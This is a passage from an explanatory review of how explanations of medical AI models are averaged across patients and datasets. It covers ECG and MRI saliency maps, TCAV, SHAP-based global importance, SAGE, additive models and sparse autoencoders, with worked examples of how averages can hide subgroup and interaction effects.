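| Old inferior infarction (scar in the heart's lower wall) | Long, deep Q waves in II, III and aVF | First half of the Q wave in aVL, II, aVF and III | aVL is not in the rule |
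| Old anterior infarction (scar in the front wall) | QS complexes in V1 to V3 | Start of the QRS complex to the R peak in V1 and V2 | Little attribution to V3 |

The two networks gave similar maps, which agree convincingly with the rules for infarction but less well for LBBB. Gumpfer and colleagues list a broad, notched R wave in V5 and V6 among the guideline signs of LBBB, but the average map concentrated almost entirely on V1. Wagner and colleagues speculate that the networks respond to a smoother start of the QRS complex.

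They describe their evidence of agreement as quantitative. The attributions are indeed numbers, but the researchers compared them with the rules by eye.

### Scoring the averages against guidelines

Gumpfer and colleagues replaced that visual comparison with a score. They trained one network for each of four conditions on the same ECG collection, and stretched or compressed every heartbeat to 500 time steps. Two cardiologists marked the part of the beat that guidelines associate with each condition. Coverage is the percentage of the total positive attribution that falls in this part. Since a random map also places some attribution there, the researchers rescaled the result:

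normalised coverage = 100 × (coverage − random coverage) / (100 − random coverage)

A normalised coverage of 100 means that all the attribution is in the marked part, and 0 means that the coverage is no better than chance. For ischemia, the plain gradient had a coverage of 32.8% and the random map 38.1%, which gives the gradient a normalised coverage of −8.6.

| Map | AV block | Ischemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block |
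|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 45 | −9 | 53 | 55 |
| Integrated gradients | −9 | −15 | 94 | 72 |
| LRP | 25 | −54 | 96 | 91 |
| LRP with SIGN | 57 | 42 | 81 | 64 |
| The ECG signal itself | −33 | −5 | 42 | 22 |

Nine of the 13 methods scored below chance for at least one condition. Many of them multiply the gradient by the signal or by its distance from a baseline, so tall waves tend to receive high attributions regardless of what the network computes. A method with this bias appears to work well for bundle branch block, where the diagnostic region is the tall QRS complex. Even the ECG signal, used as its own explanation, beats chance there. The same methods miss the low ST segment, where ischemia shows. The SIGN variant multiplies the gradient by only the sign of the signal (+1 or −1), which removes much of the bias.

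Averaging over more patients reduces random noise in the saliency maps, which is one reason Wagner and colleagues give for trusting averaged maps, but it does not remove a bias that all the maps share. A match with the guidelines is therefore stronger evidence in a condition like ischemia than in LBBB, where a match is easy to achieve.

*Fine-tuning an ECG Foundation Model to Predict Coronary CT Angiography Outcomes* (2025) describes a model that estimates the risk of disease in each coronary artery. Its developers aligned heartbeats at the R peak and averaged them over patients with low, intermediate and high predicted risk. Attributions were densest around the QRS complex and the neighbouring waves. The model may well rely on these, but an attribution method biased towards tall waves would also produce this pattern.

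*Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) aligns attributions in space by transferring them from the twelve ECG leads onto a path through the anatomy of the heart. The transferred attributions agreed better with expert annotations than the original ones, which were spread over time.

### Aligning brains

Brain researchers use software to fit each scan to a common reference brain, a step called registration. In *Contrastive self-supervised learning for neurodegenerative disorder classification*, Gryshchuk, Singh and colleagues (2025) used 2,694 magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans from four collections. Their registration could shift, rotate, scale and skew a whole scan but could not warp parts of it separately, so a point in the reference brain corresponds only roughly to the same anatomy in each patient.

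Researchers used a model to distinguish Alzheimer's disease, the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia and normal cognition. They explained its predictions with integrated gradients, using the average healthy scan as the baseline, and averaged the resulting maps for each disease. The Alzheimer's map highlighted the hippocampus, and the frontotemporal map highlighted the frontal lobe and the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. Each disease typically destroys tissue in the regions its map highlighted.

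The result is encouraging, but the method may have contributed to it. Regions that have lost tissue differ most from the baseline. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by that difference, so these regions can receive high attributions even if the model gives them no special weight. Gryshchuk and colleagues also smoothed the maps and hid low values, and the other attribution methods they tried gave diffuse, spiky maps.

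Researchers can also add up attributions within named regions, much as Wagner and colleagues did with ECG segments. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, did this for a network that detects Alzheimer's disease. The totals mostly reflected region size. When each total was divided by its average in healthy people, parts of the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus and amygdala, ranked highest. This ranking changed considerably with the LRP settings.

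Comparing patients' average map with that of healthy people can also show whether it is specific to the disease. With guided backpropagation, the average map for Alzheimer's patients was much like the one for healthy people, so it revealed little about the disease. LRP gave far more attribution to patients than to healthy people, partly because it divides up the network's score for Alzheimer's disease, which is low for most healthy people.

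In *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*, Singh, Brima and colleagues (2025) made a further correction. They divided the attribution in each of 100 brain regions by the region's volume, then subtracted the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and brain size, scanned at the same magnetic field strength. Patients with dementia are often older than the people they are compared with, so without such a correction, a map of Alzheimer's disease may partly show the effects of ageing.

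### Testing for a named concept

An average map, like a single patient's map, cannot show which property of the signal matters, such as QRS width in LBBB. Wagner and colleagues therefore also used Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which checks whether a network's output responds to a human-defined concept.

To test QRS width, they collected ECGs with a QRS complex of at least 120 milliseconds and a random set of ECGs without one. They ran both sets through the network and recorded the activity in one of its internal layers. A simple linear classifier then learned to separate the two sets. The direction in which it separates them, from narrow to wide, is the concept activation vector. For each patient with LBBB, the researchers calculated whether a small step in this direction would raise the network's output for LBBB. The TCAV score is the share of patients for whom it would:

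TCAV score = (patients with the label whose output would rise) / (all patients with the label)

A score near 1 means that the concept consistently raises the output, and a score near 0 means that it consistently lowers it. At 0.5 there is no consistent direction. Since one result could be an accident, the researchers trained ten copies of each network and ten vectors per copy, which gave 100 scores for each combination of layer, concept and diagnosis. They accepted a result only under three conditions:

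- The linear classifier separated the two sets of ECGs with more than 70% accuracy.
- The middle half of the 100 scores spanned less than 0.25.
- That middle half did not include 0.5.

Wide QRS complexes raised the output for LBBB, abnormal Q waves raised it for infarction, and meeting the voltage rule in the table above raised it for hypertrophy. These effects appeared in both networks and in almost every layer examined. Wide QRS complexes and abnormal Q waves also lowered the output for a normal ECG. TCAV can also test concepts that don't correspond to any part of the trace, such as age and sex. Being over 75 raised the output for all the diseases in some layers of XResNet, and female sex raised the output for a normal ECG in both networks.

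These results support but don't prove the claim that the networks use the cardiologists' criteria. The examples define the concept, and many patients with a wide QRS complex have a bundle branch block, so the vector may represent something else those patients have in common, such as the shape of the complex. Testing with wide QRS complexes from patients without LBBB would help separate these possibilities. The score also counts patients without measuring how much the output would change, so a concept with a tiny but consistent effect can score 1.

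### Finding subtypes within one label

Aligned maps can also be sorted into groups. Wagner and colleagues trained a network to recognise five broad classes, including infarction, without telling it where the infarction was. They then clustered the saliency maps of 702 ECGs with anterior infarction and 1,250 with inferior infarction into two groups. The groups matched the true location in 90% of cases. Clustering the heartbeats themselves gave 75%, and clustering the activity of a late layer of the network gave 61%. Putting every ECG in one group would have given 64%.

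The attribution maps contained information about the subtype that was harder to extract from the other data. But 90% is a best case, because the researchers chose the algorithm and its settings by how well the groups matched the known locations, which nobody could do when looking for unknown subtypes.

They also clustered the maps for anteroseptal infarction, which affects the front of the heart and the wall between its two sides. In one group, the R peak was missing in V1 to V3, a sign that the damage went through the full thickness of the muscle, while in the other some of the R peak remained. With LeNet, 69% of this second group were women, compared with 53% of all patients with the label. A review of ten of these women's ECGs found that they were normal variants by modern standards. XResNet gave a similar division by wave shape, but women made up only 55% of its corresponding group. Clustering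 can also help find patients for whom a model fails, though here it mainly raised doubts about the label.

### Who enters the average

LeNet gave the women's group a mean probability of anterior infarction of only 0.27, compared with 0.72 for all patients labelled with anteroseptal infarction. Few patients in the women's group could have been among the 100 highest predictions, so the average map for anterior infarction barely reflects them. The map for inferior infarction is similarly limited, since it covers no more than 8% of the ECGs with that label, of which there are at least 1,250. Because Wagner and colleagues selected by prediction and not by label, the 100 could also include patients without the disease. They used all patients with the relevant labels for their TCAV scores and clusters, so those results do not have this selection problem.

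Other studies select cases in a similar way. Gryshchuk and colleagues averaged only correctly classified scans. The model's average sensitivity was 73%, so this left out roughly a quarter of the scans. Gumpfer and colleagues used only patients whom the network correctly flagged. They also excluded recordings with fewer than three detectable heartbeats. This may have removed some of the most severe cases of AV block, which often slows the heart. *CardioLoom* (2026), which presents a large ECG model, chose examples for expert review from correctly flagged ECGs, in order of predicted probability.

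*Uncovering convolutional neural network decisions for diagnosing multiple sclerosis on conventional MRI* reports that maps are usually sharper and less diffuse when the classification score is high. Selecting confident predictions therefore gives clearer maps, but it also makes the disease-level picture look cleaner than the model's behaviour across all patients with the disease.

An example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose 200 patients have a disease, 150 in a typical form and 50 in an atypical one. In the typical form, lead V1 receives 80% of the attribution and V6 receives 10%, while in the atypical form V1 receives 20% and V6 receives 60%. The model flags 140 of the typical patients but only 10 of the atypical ones, and its 100 highest predictions are all for typical patients.

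| Patients in the average | Number | Share of V1 | Share of V6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 highest predictions | 100 | 80% | 10% |
| All correctly flagged | 150 | 76% | 13% |
| All with the disease | 200 | 65% | 23% |
| Missed by the model | 50 | 32% | 50% |

A cardiologist who saw only the first row would conclude that the model hardly uses lead V6, and including every correctly flagged patient would barely change that conclusion. Only the average over missed patients shows that V6 dominates in most of them, which would be a reason to examine how the model handles that lead.

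Böhle and colleagues, unusually, published separate averages for all four outcomes: correctly flagged patients, missed patients, healthy people wrongly flagged and healthy people correctly left unflagged. With LRP, the wrongly flagged people had weaker attributions than the true patients, but in similar regions. With guided backpropagation, the errors had the strongest attributions, spread widely over the brain. They suggest that the network was unsure about these scans, so small changes could easily have altered its output. Whether a model's errors have weak or strong attributions therefore depends on the attribution method, and a map of missed patients is hard to interpret without the other three maps.

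Researchers can average the maps of all patients. *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns* (2022) averaged the maps of all 502 test scans and compared the result with a map of the regions that earlier imaging studies had linked to the disease. Even when every patient is included, they may not count equally. LRP and integrated gradients divide up a model's score, so a patient with a low score adds less to the average unless the researchers first rescale each map, as Gumpfer and colleagues did.

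Averaging over all patients can also hide a difference in performance. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* presents explanation maps averaged over all patients of each sex. The women's and men's maps show no clear difference, although the model was more accurate for women.

An average over all true cases also depends on the labels being right. Boubekki, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining deep learning for ECG using time-localized clusters*, grouped the moments of each ECG by the network's internal activity and included recordings that the network had misclassified. In two of their three published examples of misclassification, a clinical review found signs of an earlier infarction in ECGs that had been wrongly labelled normal. The third was a ten-second recording labelled "conduction disturbance" because of three abnormal beats.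 The network classified it as normal, and a typical heartbeat computed from it would probably have looked normal too.

The label "conduction disturbance" covers left and right bundle branch block as well as AV block. Boubekki and colleagues found that the groups for this label were fragmented and uncertain around the QRS complex, which they attribute to this mix of conditions. An average map for such a label may not describe any of the conditions it covers.

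## How is the behaviour of the whole model summarised across a dataset?

A dataset-level explanation pools all the patients in a dataset and usually gives each input a single importance score. Like averaging across patients with one disease, this works better for tabular data than for raw images. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2026) trained three kinds of model to recognise handwritten digits. The most important pixels differed between the models, because individual pixels are not enough to identify a digit.

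### The mean absolute SHAP value

The usual score is the mean absolute SHAP value. For input *i* and *n* patients, it is

importance(*i*) = ( |φ₁(*i*)| + |φ₂(*i*)| + … + |φₙ(*i*)| ) / *n*

where φ₁(*i*) is the input's SHAP value for the first patient, and so on. The two-input model of 30-day mortality shows how this works. Its dataset contains four types of patient in equal numbers.

| Patient | Predicted risk | SHAP value of lactate | SHAP value of age |
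|---|---|---|---|
| High lactate, over 70 | 0.40 | +0.125 | +0.10 |
| High lactate, not over 70 | 0.15 | +0.075 | −0.10 |
| Normal lactate, over 70 | 0.10 | −0.125 | +0.05 |
| Normal lactate, not over 70 | 0.05 | −0.075 | −0.05 |
| Mean | 0.175 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | | 0.10 | 0.075 |

The model uses both inputs, but the signed values for each average zero, so the score ignores the sign. A bar chart of these scores is the standard dataset-level explanation. Here it would show that lactate matters somewhat more than age, but not whether high lactate raises or lowers the risk, or that lactate has a larger effect in patients over 70.

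Models with similar accuracy may rank the inputs differently. Lin and Fukuyama trained a decision tree, an ensemble of trees and a neural network to distinguish Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment and normal cognition. The models' accuracies were between 91% and 93%. All three ranked a dementia rating based on interviews with the patient and a care partner first, but they differed on which inputs came next. The data may explain part of the difference, because the neural network could not handle missing values and used only 737 of the 2,422 patients.

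Developers often use these charts to decide which inputs to drop, but an input with a low score is not always safe to drop. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that an input the model uses can have a SHAP value of zero for every possible patient, so its mean absolute value is zero too. They also proved that developers can solve this problem by shuffling each column of the table separately before computing the SHAP values, so that each row becomes a random mixture of different patients' values. If an input's score is still close to zero, dropping it will have little effect on the predictions. This holds even if KernelSHAP approximates the true SHAP values poorly. However, the score now averages over many impossible patients, so it describes less accurately how the model treats real ones.

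### Four plots of one mortality model

The individual SHAP values contain much more than their average. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Explainable AI for Trees* with a model that predicts death from 79 inputs, including age, sex, blood pressure and laboratory values. They trained it on a survey that examined people across the United States between 1971 and 1974. Of the 14,407 people in their dataset, 4,785 had died by 1992. The model is an ensemble of 6,765 small decision trees. Its output is the logarithm of a relative death rate, so adding 0.7 to it roughly doubles the rate.

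Explaining every prediction takes about 1.1 million SHAP values. Computing that many is practical because Lundberg and colleagues found a fast, exact algorithm for decision trees. They then drew four kinds of plot.

The bar chart shows the mean absolute SHAP value of each input. The summary plot, or beeswarm plot, replaces each bar with a row of dots, one per person. A dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the person's value for that input is high or low. Dots pile up where many people have similar SHAP values. The colours showed, for example, that the model assigns men a higher risk than women.

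The summary plot also shows rare but large effects. Suppose an abnormal blood result gives one person in 100 a SHAP value of +1.98 and everyone else −0.02. A second input gives half the people +0.04 and the other half −0.04. Both inputs have a mean absolute SHAP value of about 0.04, so their bars are equally long. But the abnormal result multiplies a person's predicted death rate by about seven, while the second input changes it by about 8%. In the mortality model, many laboratory values had rare, large effects like this, and these always raised the risk. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that many factors can make people die abnormally early, but few can make them live abnormally long.

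A dependence plot covers one input. The horizontal axis is the input's value, the vertical axis is its SHAP value, and each dot is again a person. For systolic blood pressure, the plot reproduced the known point at which risk begins to rise. It also showed that people with the same blood pressure could have quite different SHAP values. This vertical spread indicates that the input interacts with another. At 180 mmHg, for example, the SHAP values were higher for younger people than for older ones.

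Because the output is logarithmic, this pattern means that high blood pressure multiplies the predicted death rate by a larger factor in younger people. A smaller factor could still mean more additional deaths among older people, because their death rate is much higher to begin with.

An interaction plot isolates the part of an input's effect that depends on a second input. It uses SHAP interaction values, which split each SHAP value into a main effect and a share of the interaction with every other input. In the two-input model, high lactate has a main effect of +0.10 for everyone. The interaction adds 0.025 for patients over 70 and subtracts 0.025 for the rest, which gives the 0.125 and 0.075 in the table. In the mortality model, the interaction between age and sex showed that the difference in risk between men and women was largest at 60. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that cardiovascular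 deaths among men may explain this. The summary plot does not show the pattern clearly, because the model gives men a higher risk at every age.

### Importance to the output and importance to accuracy

A large mean absolute SHAP value shows that an input moves the predictions, but not that it makes them more accurate. Permutation importance measures the contribution to accuracy. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), a study of economic games, describes the procedure:

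1. Measure the model's error on cases that were not in its training data.
2. Shuffle one input's values among these cases and leave the other inputs unchanged.
3. Measure the error again. The increase is the input's importance.
4. Repeat with new shuffles (30 times in this study) to see how much the result varies.

Shapley additive global importance (SAGE) applies the Shapley formula to accuracy. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define the predictive power of a set of inputs *S* as

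*v*(*S*) = (error when predicting the mean for everyone) − (error when the model knows only the inputs in *S*)

SAGE values divide the full model's predictive power among the inputs, just as SHAP values divide a single prediction. An input's SAGE value is the average of its SHAP values computed for the model's error on each patient.

A small example shows how far the two kinds of importance can differ. Suppose the true risk of death is 0.30 for patients with high lactate and 0.10 for the rest, and each group is half of the total. A model has learned this correctly, but it has also picked up an accident in its training data. It adds 0.05 to the risk if the patient's record number is even and subtracts 0.05 if it is odd. Record numbers have nothing to do with survival. With mean squared error as the measure of accuracy, the scores for new patients are:

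| Score | Lactate | Record number |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Permutation importance | 0.02 | 0 |
| SAGE | 0.01 | −0.0025 |

The record number's mean absolute SHAP value is half that of lactate. Its permutation importance is zero, because shuffling replaces one set of meaningless numbers with another. Its SAGE value is negative, because the model would be more accurate without it. An auditor checking whether the model relies on meaningless inputs needs the SHAP value, since a permutation importance of zero could also mean that the model ignores the record number. A developer deciding whether an input is worth collecting needs either permutation importance or SAGE.

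SAGE and permutation importance can give similar results. Covert and colleagues tested the scores by retraining models on thousands of subsets of inputs and correlating each subset's total importance with the new model's performance. For a model that classifies breast cancer subtypes from gene activity, the correlation was 0.861 for SAGE and 0.858 for permutation importance. Scoring each gene by how well it predicts the subtype on its own did slightly better, at 0.872. Scoring genes by removing one at a time and retraining gave almost no correlation (−0.04), presumably because other genes carry much of the same information. The SAGE ranking was medically plausible, since the top gene, BCL11A, has a known link to an aggressive form of breast cancer, and BRCA1 and BRCA2 also ranked high.

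Choosing inputs by either kind of Shapley score does not guarantee a good subset. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites counterexamples showing that the properties that define Shapley values are not enough to ensure one.

### Correlated inputs

Like marginal SHAP, permutation importance runs the model on impossible patients. For example, if a table contains both systolic and mean blood pressure, shuffling one produces patients whose mean pressure is above their systolic pressure. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that permutation scores mislead when the inputs are correlated and the model is flexible.

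*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) shows that an input's score can stay high however strongly it correlates with another input, because shuffling one breaks the match between the two. Two nearly identical blood tests could therefore both appear essential, even though either could replace the other.

One remedy is to restrict the shuffling so that the combinations stay realistic. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) compares restricted and ordinary scores on housing data. The ordinary scores were much less distorted for a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) than for the other models.

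SAGE has a similar difficulty. Its formal definition takes the conditional approach to missing inputs, so an input that the model never uses can gain importance through correlation. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that most inputs then receive some importance, which makes the list unmanageable. Covert and colleagues had already noted that giving importance to unused inputs may sometimes be desirable. Their software, however, takes the marginal approach, which brings back the impossible combinations of inputs.

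### Building all the levels together

The scores so far jump from single patients to the whole dataset. Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2020), in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, instead build a tree with single cases at the bottom, groups in the middle and one explanation of the whole dataset at the top. Their method, MAME, starts from local surrogates. A local surrogate is a simple linear model that imitates the complex model for cases very similar to a particular one, and its weights serve as the explanation. MAME chooses the weights θᵢ for all cases *i* at once by minimising

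Σᵢ ( misfitᵢ + αᵢ‖θᵢ‖₁ ) + β Σᵢ﹤ⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖₂

The misfit is the squared difference between the surrogate's outputs and the complex model's. The α term keeps explanations short by pushing small weights to zero. The last term penalises differences between the explanations of linked cases, and *w*ᵢⱼ sets the strength of each link. When β is zero, every case has its own explanation. As β rises, explanations merge into groups until all cases share one explanation. Ramamurthy and colleagues prove that the explanations of linked cases never move further apart as β rises, so the groups form a proper tree.

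MAME was not tested on clinical data. In a study of pumps in 2,500 oil wells, an expert recognised two of the groups as pumps from better and worse manufacturers. In another test, 30 data scientists used four group explanations to guess a model's predictions about loan applicants. Those who saw MAME's groups matched the applicant to the right group in about seven out of ten trials, compared with fewer than three out of ten for each of two rival methods.

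The groups depend heavily on which cases are linked. In the tests on public datasets, Ramamurthy and colleagues linked only cases that were neighbours when ranked by predicted output, so each group is a band of similar predictions. Linking patients this way could put two who are at high risk for different reasons in the same group. A hospital could instead link patients with the same diagnosis, which would bring the middle of the tree closer to a disease-level explanation.

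Li, Cummings and Mintz (2020), in *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction*, also combine local surrogates, but they select the best ones instead of merging them. Each surrogate applies to patients within a certain distance of one patient. Coverage is the number of patients to whom at least one selected surrogate applies. A surrogate's fidelity is the share of the patients it applies to for whom its prediction matches the model's, and the selection's fidelity is the lowest among its surrogates. An optimisation program finds the selection with the greatest coverage, given a minimum fidelity and a maximum number of surrogates.

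The test used data from 779 people in a Parkinson's disease study, 231 of them healthy. A random forest sorted them into four classes of disease progression and one class for people without the disease. Single decision trees that imitated the whole forest had a fidelity of about 0.7, while the selected surrogates reached 0.9.

That comparison favours the surrogates, because the trees covered everyone and the surrogates covered only 40% to 50% of the data. The trees matched the forest for about 70% of all patients, while the surrogates are known to match it for only about 36% to 45% and offer no explanation for the patients they don't cover. The covered patients may also be easier cases, for whom a single tree might do equally well. The surrogates did no better than the trees when the task was only to detect whether a person had the disease. Even a surrogate with perfect fidelity, which gives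 the same answers as the model, could be using different inputs to reach them.

### Curves that people can read

An additive model needs no pooling of patients, because its formula already describes its behaviour for everyone:

log-odds = *b*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ)

An additive model resembles logistic regression, except that each input has a curve instead of a fixed weight. The curves are the dataset-level explanation, and reading each curve at a patient's value for that input gives the patient-level explanation. An input's value has the same effect whatever the other inputs are, so its dependence plot has no vertical spread. For the same reason, the model cannot represent a blood pressure effect that varies with age unless its developers add a term for that pair of inputs.

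Curves are better than fixed weights for interpretation as well as accuracy. Lundberg and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. When the true relationship was moderately curved, a linear model began to give weight to irrelevant inputs.

Raw ECGs have too many inputs for this approach, since ten seconds of twelve leads at 250 measurements per second would need 30,000 curves. *Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) first uses a neural network to estimate the probability of each of 71 conventional ECG diagnoses and findings, such as atrial fibrillation. An additive model with a curve for each probability then combines them with seven simpler inputs, such as age, sex and QRS duration, to predict structural heart disease. This is damage to the valves, muscle or chambers,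 which doctors normally confirm by ultrasound.

Zhou and colleagues trained it on 72,475 ECGs and tested it on 5,442 patients from the same medical centre.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, seven simple inputs | 0.748 |
| Logistic regression, with the 71 probabilities added | 0.808 |
| Deep network applied directly to the ECG | 0.820 |
| Additive model | 0.828 |

The additive model's lead over the deep network is small, and their confidence intervals overlap. Even equal accuracy is notable, because it means the readable final stage did not make predictions worse here. The four published curves, for inferior infarction, atrial fibrillation, left ventricular hypertrophy and non-diagnostic T wave abnormalities, generally rise with the probability of the finding, as a cardiologist would expect.

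Only the final stage is readable, however. A curve shows how a high probability of hypertrophy affects the predicted risk, but not why the network assigned that probability. Some of the 71 findings also overlap, such as hypertrophy and the voltage criteria for it, so the model can divide one effect among several curves. The label combines several heart conditions, and Zhou and colleagues did not test the model at other hospitals. The curves also do not show which patients the model works less well for. Its AUROC was 0.835 for patients under 60 but 0.760 for those aged 80 or over, and the deep network showed a similar decline.

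### Listing a network's internal features

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for describing what a network represents internally. Each layer of a network turns an ECG into a list of numbers, and a single number may reflect several properties of the trace. The autoencoder is a second network that converts this list into a longer list of entries called features, only a few of which are active for any one ECG. It is trained to reconstruct the original list from these features. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable property, such as a wide QRS complex.

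*ECG-InterpBench* (Duan and Qiu, 2026) tested this on six large ECG networks. The benchmark comprises 450 autoencoders, one for each combination of network, depth (five per network), feature-list length (five) and random starting point (three). Each autoencoder turns 768 numbers into a list of between 768 and 24,576 features, of which 96 are active on average. For each of 49 ECG measurements, the benchmark selects the feature that correlates best with that measurement on training data, then checks the correlation on other patients' ECGs. The table gives the range across the six networks for one list length.

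| What predicts the measurement | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| All 768 original numbers together | 0.65 to 0.77 |
| The best single original number | 0.30 to 0.42 |
| The best single autoencoder feature | 0.27 to 0.34 |
| The best single feature from a random list | 0.19 to 0.29 |

The networks contain the clinical information, but they spread it over many numbers, and the autoencoders did not gather it into single features. In all six networks, the best original number tracked the measurements more closely than the best autoencoder feature. The benchmark's main text emphasises that the autoencoders beat random lists, but the original numbers are a harder comparison and are available without an autoencoder. Heart rate and QRS duration were among the easiest properties to find.

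The lists were also unstable. Retraining an autoencoder from a different starting point produced substantially different features, although the selected features as a group covered much of the same information. A clinician therefore could not assume that a feature named in one autoencoder's list would appear in another's. In the longest lists, about 60% of the features were never active.

Autoencoder features worked better than the original numbers for changing one property without changing others. Duan and Qiu altered a few features at a time to shift a network's estimate of one measurement by a set amount, then recorded how far its estimates of unrelated measurements moved. Those estimates moved less with autoencoder features in all five networks that qualified for the test, but only 5 to 15 of the 49 measurements qualified in each network.

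A list of features describes what a network could use, but a model built on that network may not use most of them. To explain a diagnosis, researchers would still have to find out which features affect the model's output. The benchmark does not test this, and Duan and Qiu say that it does not establish clinical utility.

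## What is lost when explanations are averaged?

The mean absolute SHAP value of an input is a weighted average over any set of groups that together include every patient:

overall importance = Σ (group's share of the patients) × (importance within the group)

When explanations are averaged over all patients, a small group has little influence on an input's average score, however much the input matters to its members. Suppose a model predicts the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm for 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are on dialysis because their kidneys have failed. Potassium can build up in their blood and disturb the heartbeat. The model relies heavily on potassium level for these patients and hardly uses it for the others.

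| Patients | Number | Importance of potassium | Importance of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not on dialysis | 950 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| On dialysis | 50 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.0245 | 0.04 |

The overall score for potassium is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0245. Potassium would rank below age in a bar chart, even though it is more than seven times as important as age for dialysis patients.

The overall score sets only a loose upper limit on a group's score, equal to the overall score divided by the group's share. The limit is 0.49 for a group of 5%. For a group of 2%, it is above 1, which rules nothing out if the model's output is a probability.

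The simplest remedy is to show the distribution instead of the mean. In a summary plot like that of Lundberg and colleagues, the dialysis patients would appear as dots far from zero, but a reader would still have to find out who they were. Reporting the score for each group solves that problem if researchers choose the right groups. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the protocol for a study of AI that detects prostate cancer on MRI scans, specifies its groups before anyone analyses the test data. They include three age bands and groups defined by ethnicity, smoking, diabetes and family history, and the study will examine whether clinical information contributes differently in each. Fixing the groups in advance stops researchers from trying many divisions and reporting the most striking one.

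The formula holds only if the analyst compares every patient with the same background population. In the two-input model of 30-day mortality, age has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.075. If the analyst instead compared patients over 70 only with each other, and younger patients only with each other, age would score zero in both groups because it would not vary within either. A dialysis unit that used only its own patients as the background would find that being on dialysis had no importance.

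*Contrasting Global and Patient-Specific Regression Models via a Neural Network Representation* (2026) gives a clinical example of a small group that the overall description does not fit. Researchers fitted one regression to predict all patients' scores on a respiratory questionnaire, then a local regression for each patient. The weights were similar for most patients but clearly different in two subgroups. In one of these subgroups, which had 30 patients, the local regressions reduced the typical error from 0.83 to 0.73. Some of that gain may come from using many regressions instead of one.

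### Effects that cancel

Averaging signed values can hide an effect completely. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 patients take a drug that lowers their predicted risk by 0.40, whatever their other values. SHAP compares each patient with the average, so the drug's SHAP value is −0.38 for these patients and +0.02 for the other 950. The values sum to 950 × 0.02 − 50 × 0.38 = 0, so their average is also 0.

If the inputs are independent, every input's signed SHAP values average zero over the background population, in any model. Averaging the absolute values instead gives the drug a score of 0.038, but a drug that raised the risk by 0.40 would have the same score. The score is also less than a tenth of the change that the drug makes to a patient's predicted risk. The signed average is informative again within a group. Among patients who take the drug, it is −0.38.

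Interactions can cause the same kind of cancellation in a partial dependence curve, which shows how the average prediction changes with one input. To draw it, an analyst sets the input to one value for every patient, leaves the other inputs unchanged and averages the predictions, then repeats this for other values. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the prediction for one patient changes with that input. The partial dependence curve is the average of all the patients' ICE curves.

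Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, simulated 1,000 cases with three independent inputs, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The outcome was

*Y* = 0.2*X*₁ − 5*X*₂ + 10*X*₂ × (1 if *X*₃ ≥ 0, otherwise 0) + noise

The effect of *X*₂ is equally strong in both halves of the data, but it has opposite directions:

| Value of *X*₂ | Contribution if *X*₃ is negative | Contribution if *X*₃ is zero or more | Average |
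|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −5 | +5 | 0 |

The partial dependence curve of a model trained on these data was nearly flat, wrongly suggesting that *X*₂ did not matter, but the individual curves rose or fell steeply and crossed in the middle. Intravenous fluid could produce this pattern in a clinical model if it lowered the predicted risk for dehydrated patients and raised it for patients with heart failure.

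A bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values would at least show that *X*₂ matters. Its score, calculated from the formula, is 1.25, compared with 0.1 for *X*₁. But the chart would not show that the effect of *X*₂ changes direction. *X*₃ also scores 1.25, because SHAP splits the interaction equally between *X*₂ and *X*₃.

Plotting every individual curve works well for a few dozen patients. With many more, the curves overlap so much that they can hide the interesting ones, as *VINE* (2019) points out. Goldstein and colleagues suggest starting all the curves at zero, so that only differences in shape remain, and colouring them by a second input. In data on house prices, the average curve for home age was almost flat. When the curves were coloured by number of rooms, predicted prices appeared to rise with age in areas where homes had many rooms and fall where they had few. The analyst still has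 to guess which second input to use.

### Correlated inputs

When features are correlated, the importance of one medical fact can be split between them. Blood levels of creatinine and urea, for example, both rise when the kidneys fail. Suppose the two are almost perfectly correlated, and a model uses them equally, with a combined importance of 0.06. Each would score about 0.03, below age at 0.04, although kidney function affects the model's predictions more than age does. Another model could be just as accurate using creatinine alone, which would then score 0.06.

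Reporting a single score for kidney function avoids this problem. The analyst should add the two SHAP values for each patient before taking the absolute value. Adding the absolute values instead would overstate the pair's importance if the two inputs pushed some predictions in opposite directions.

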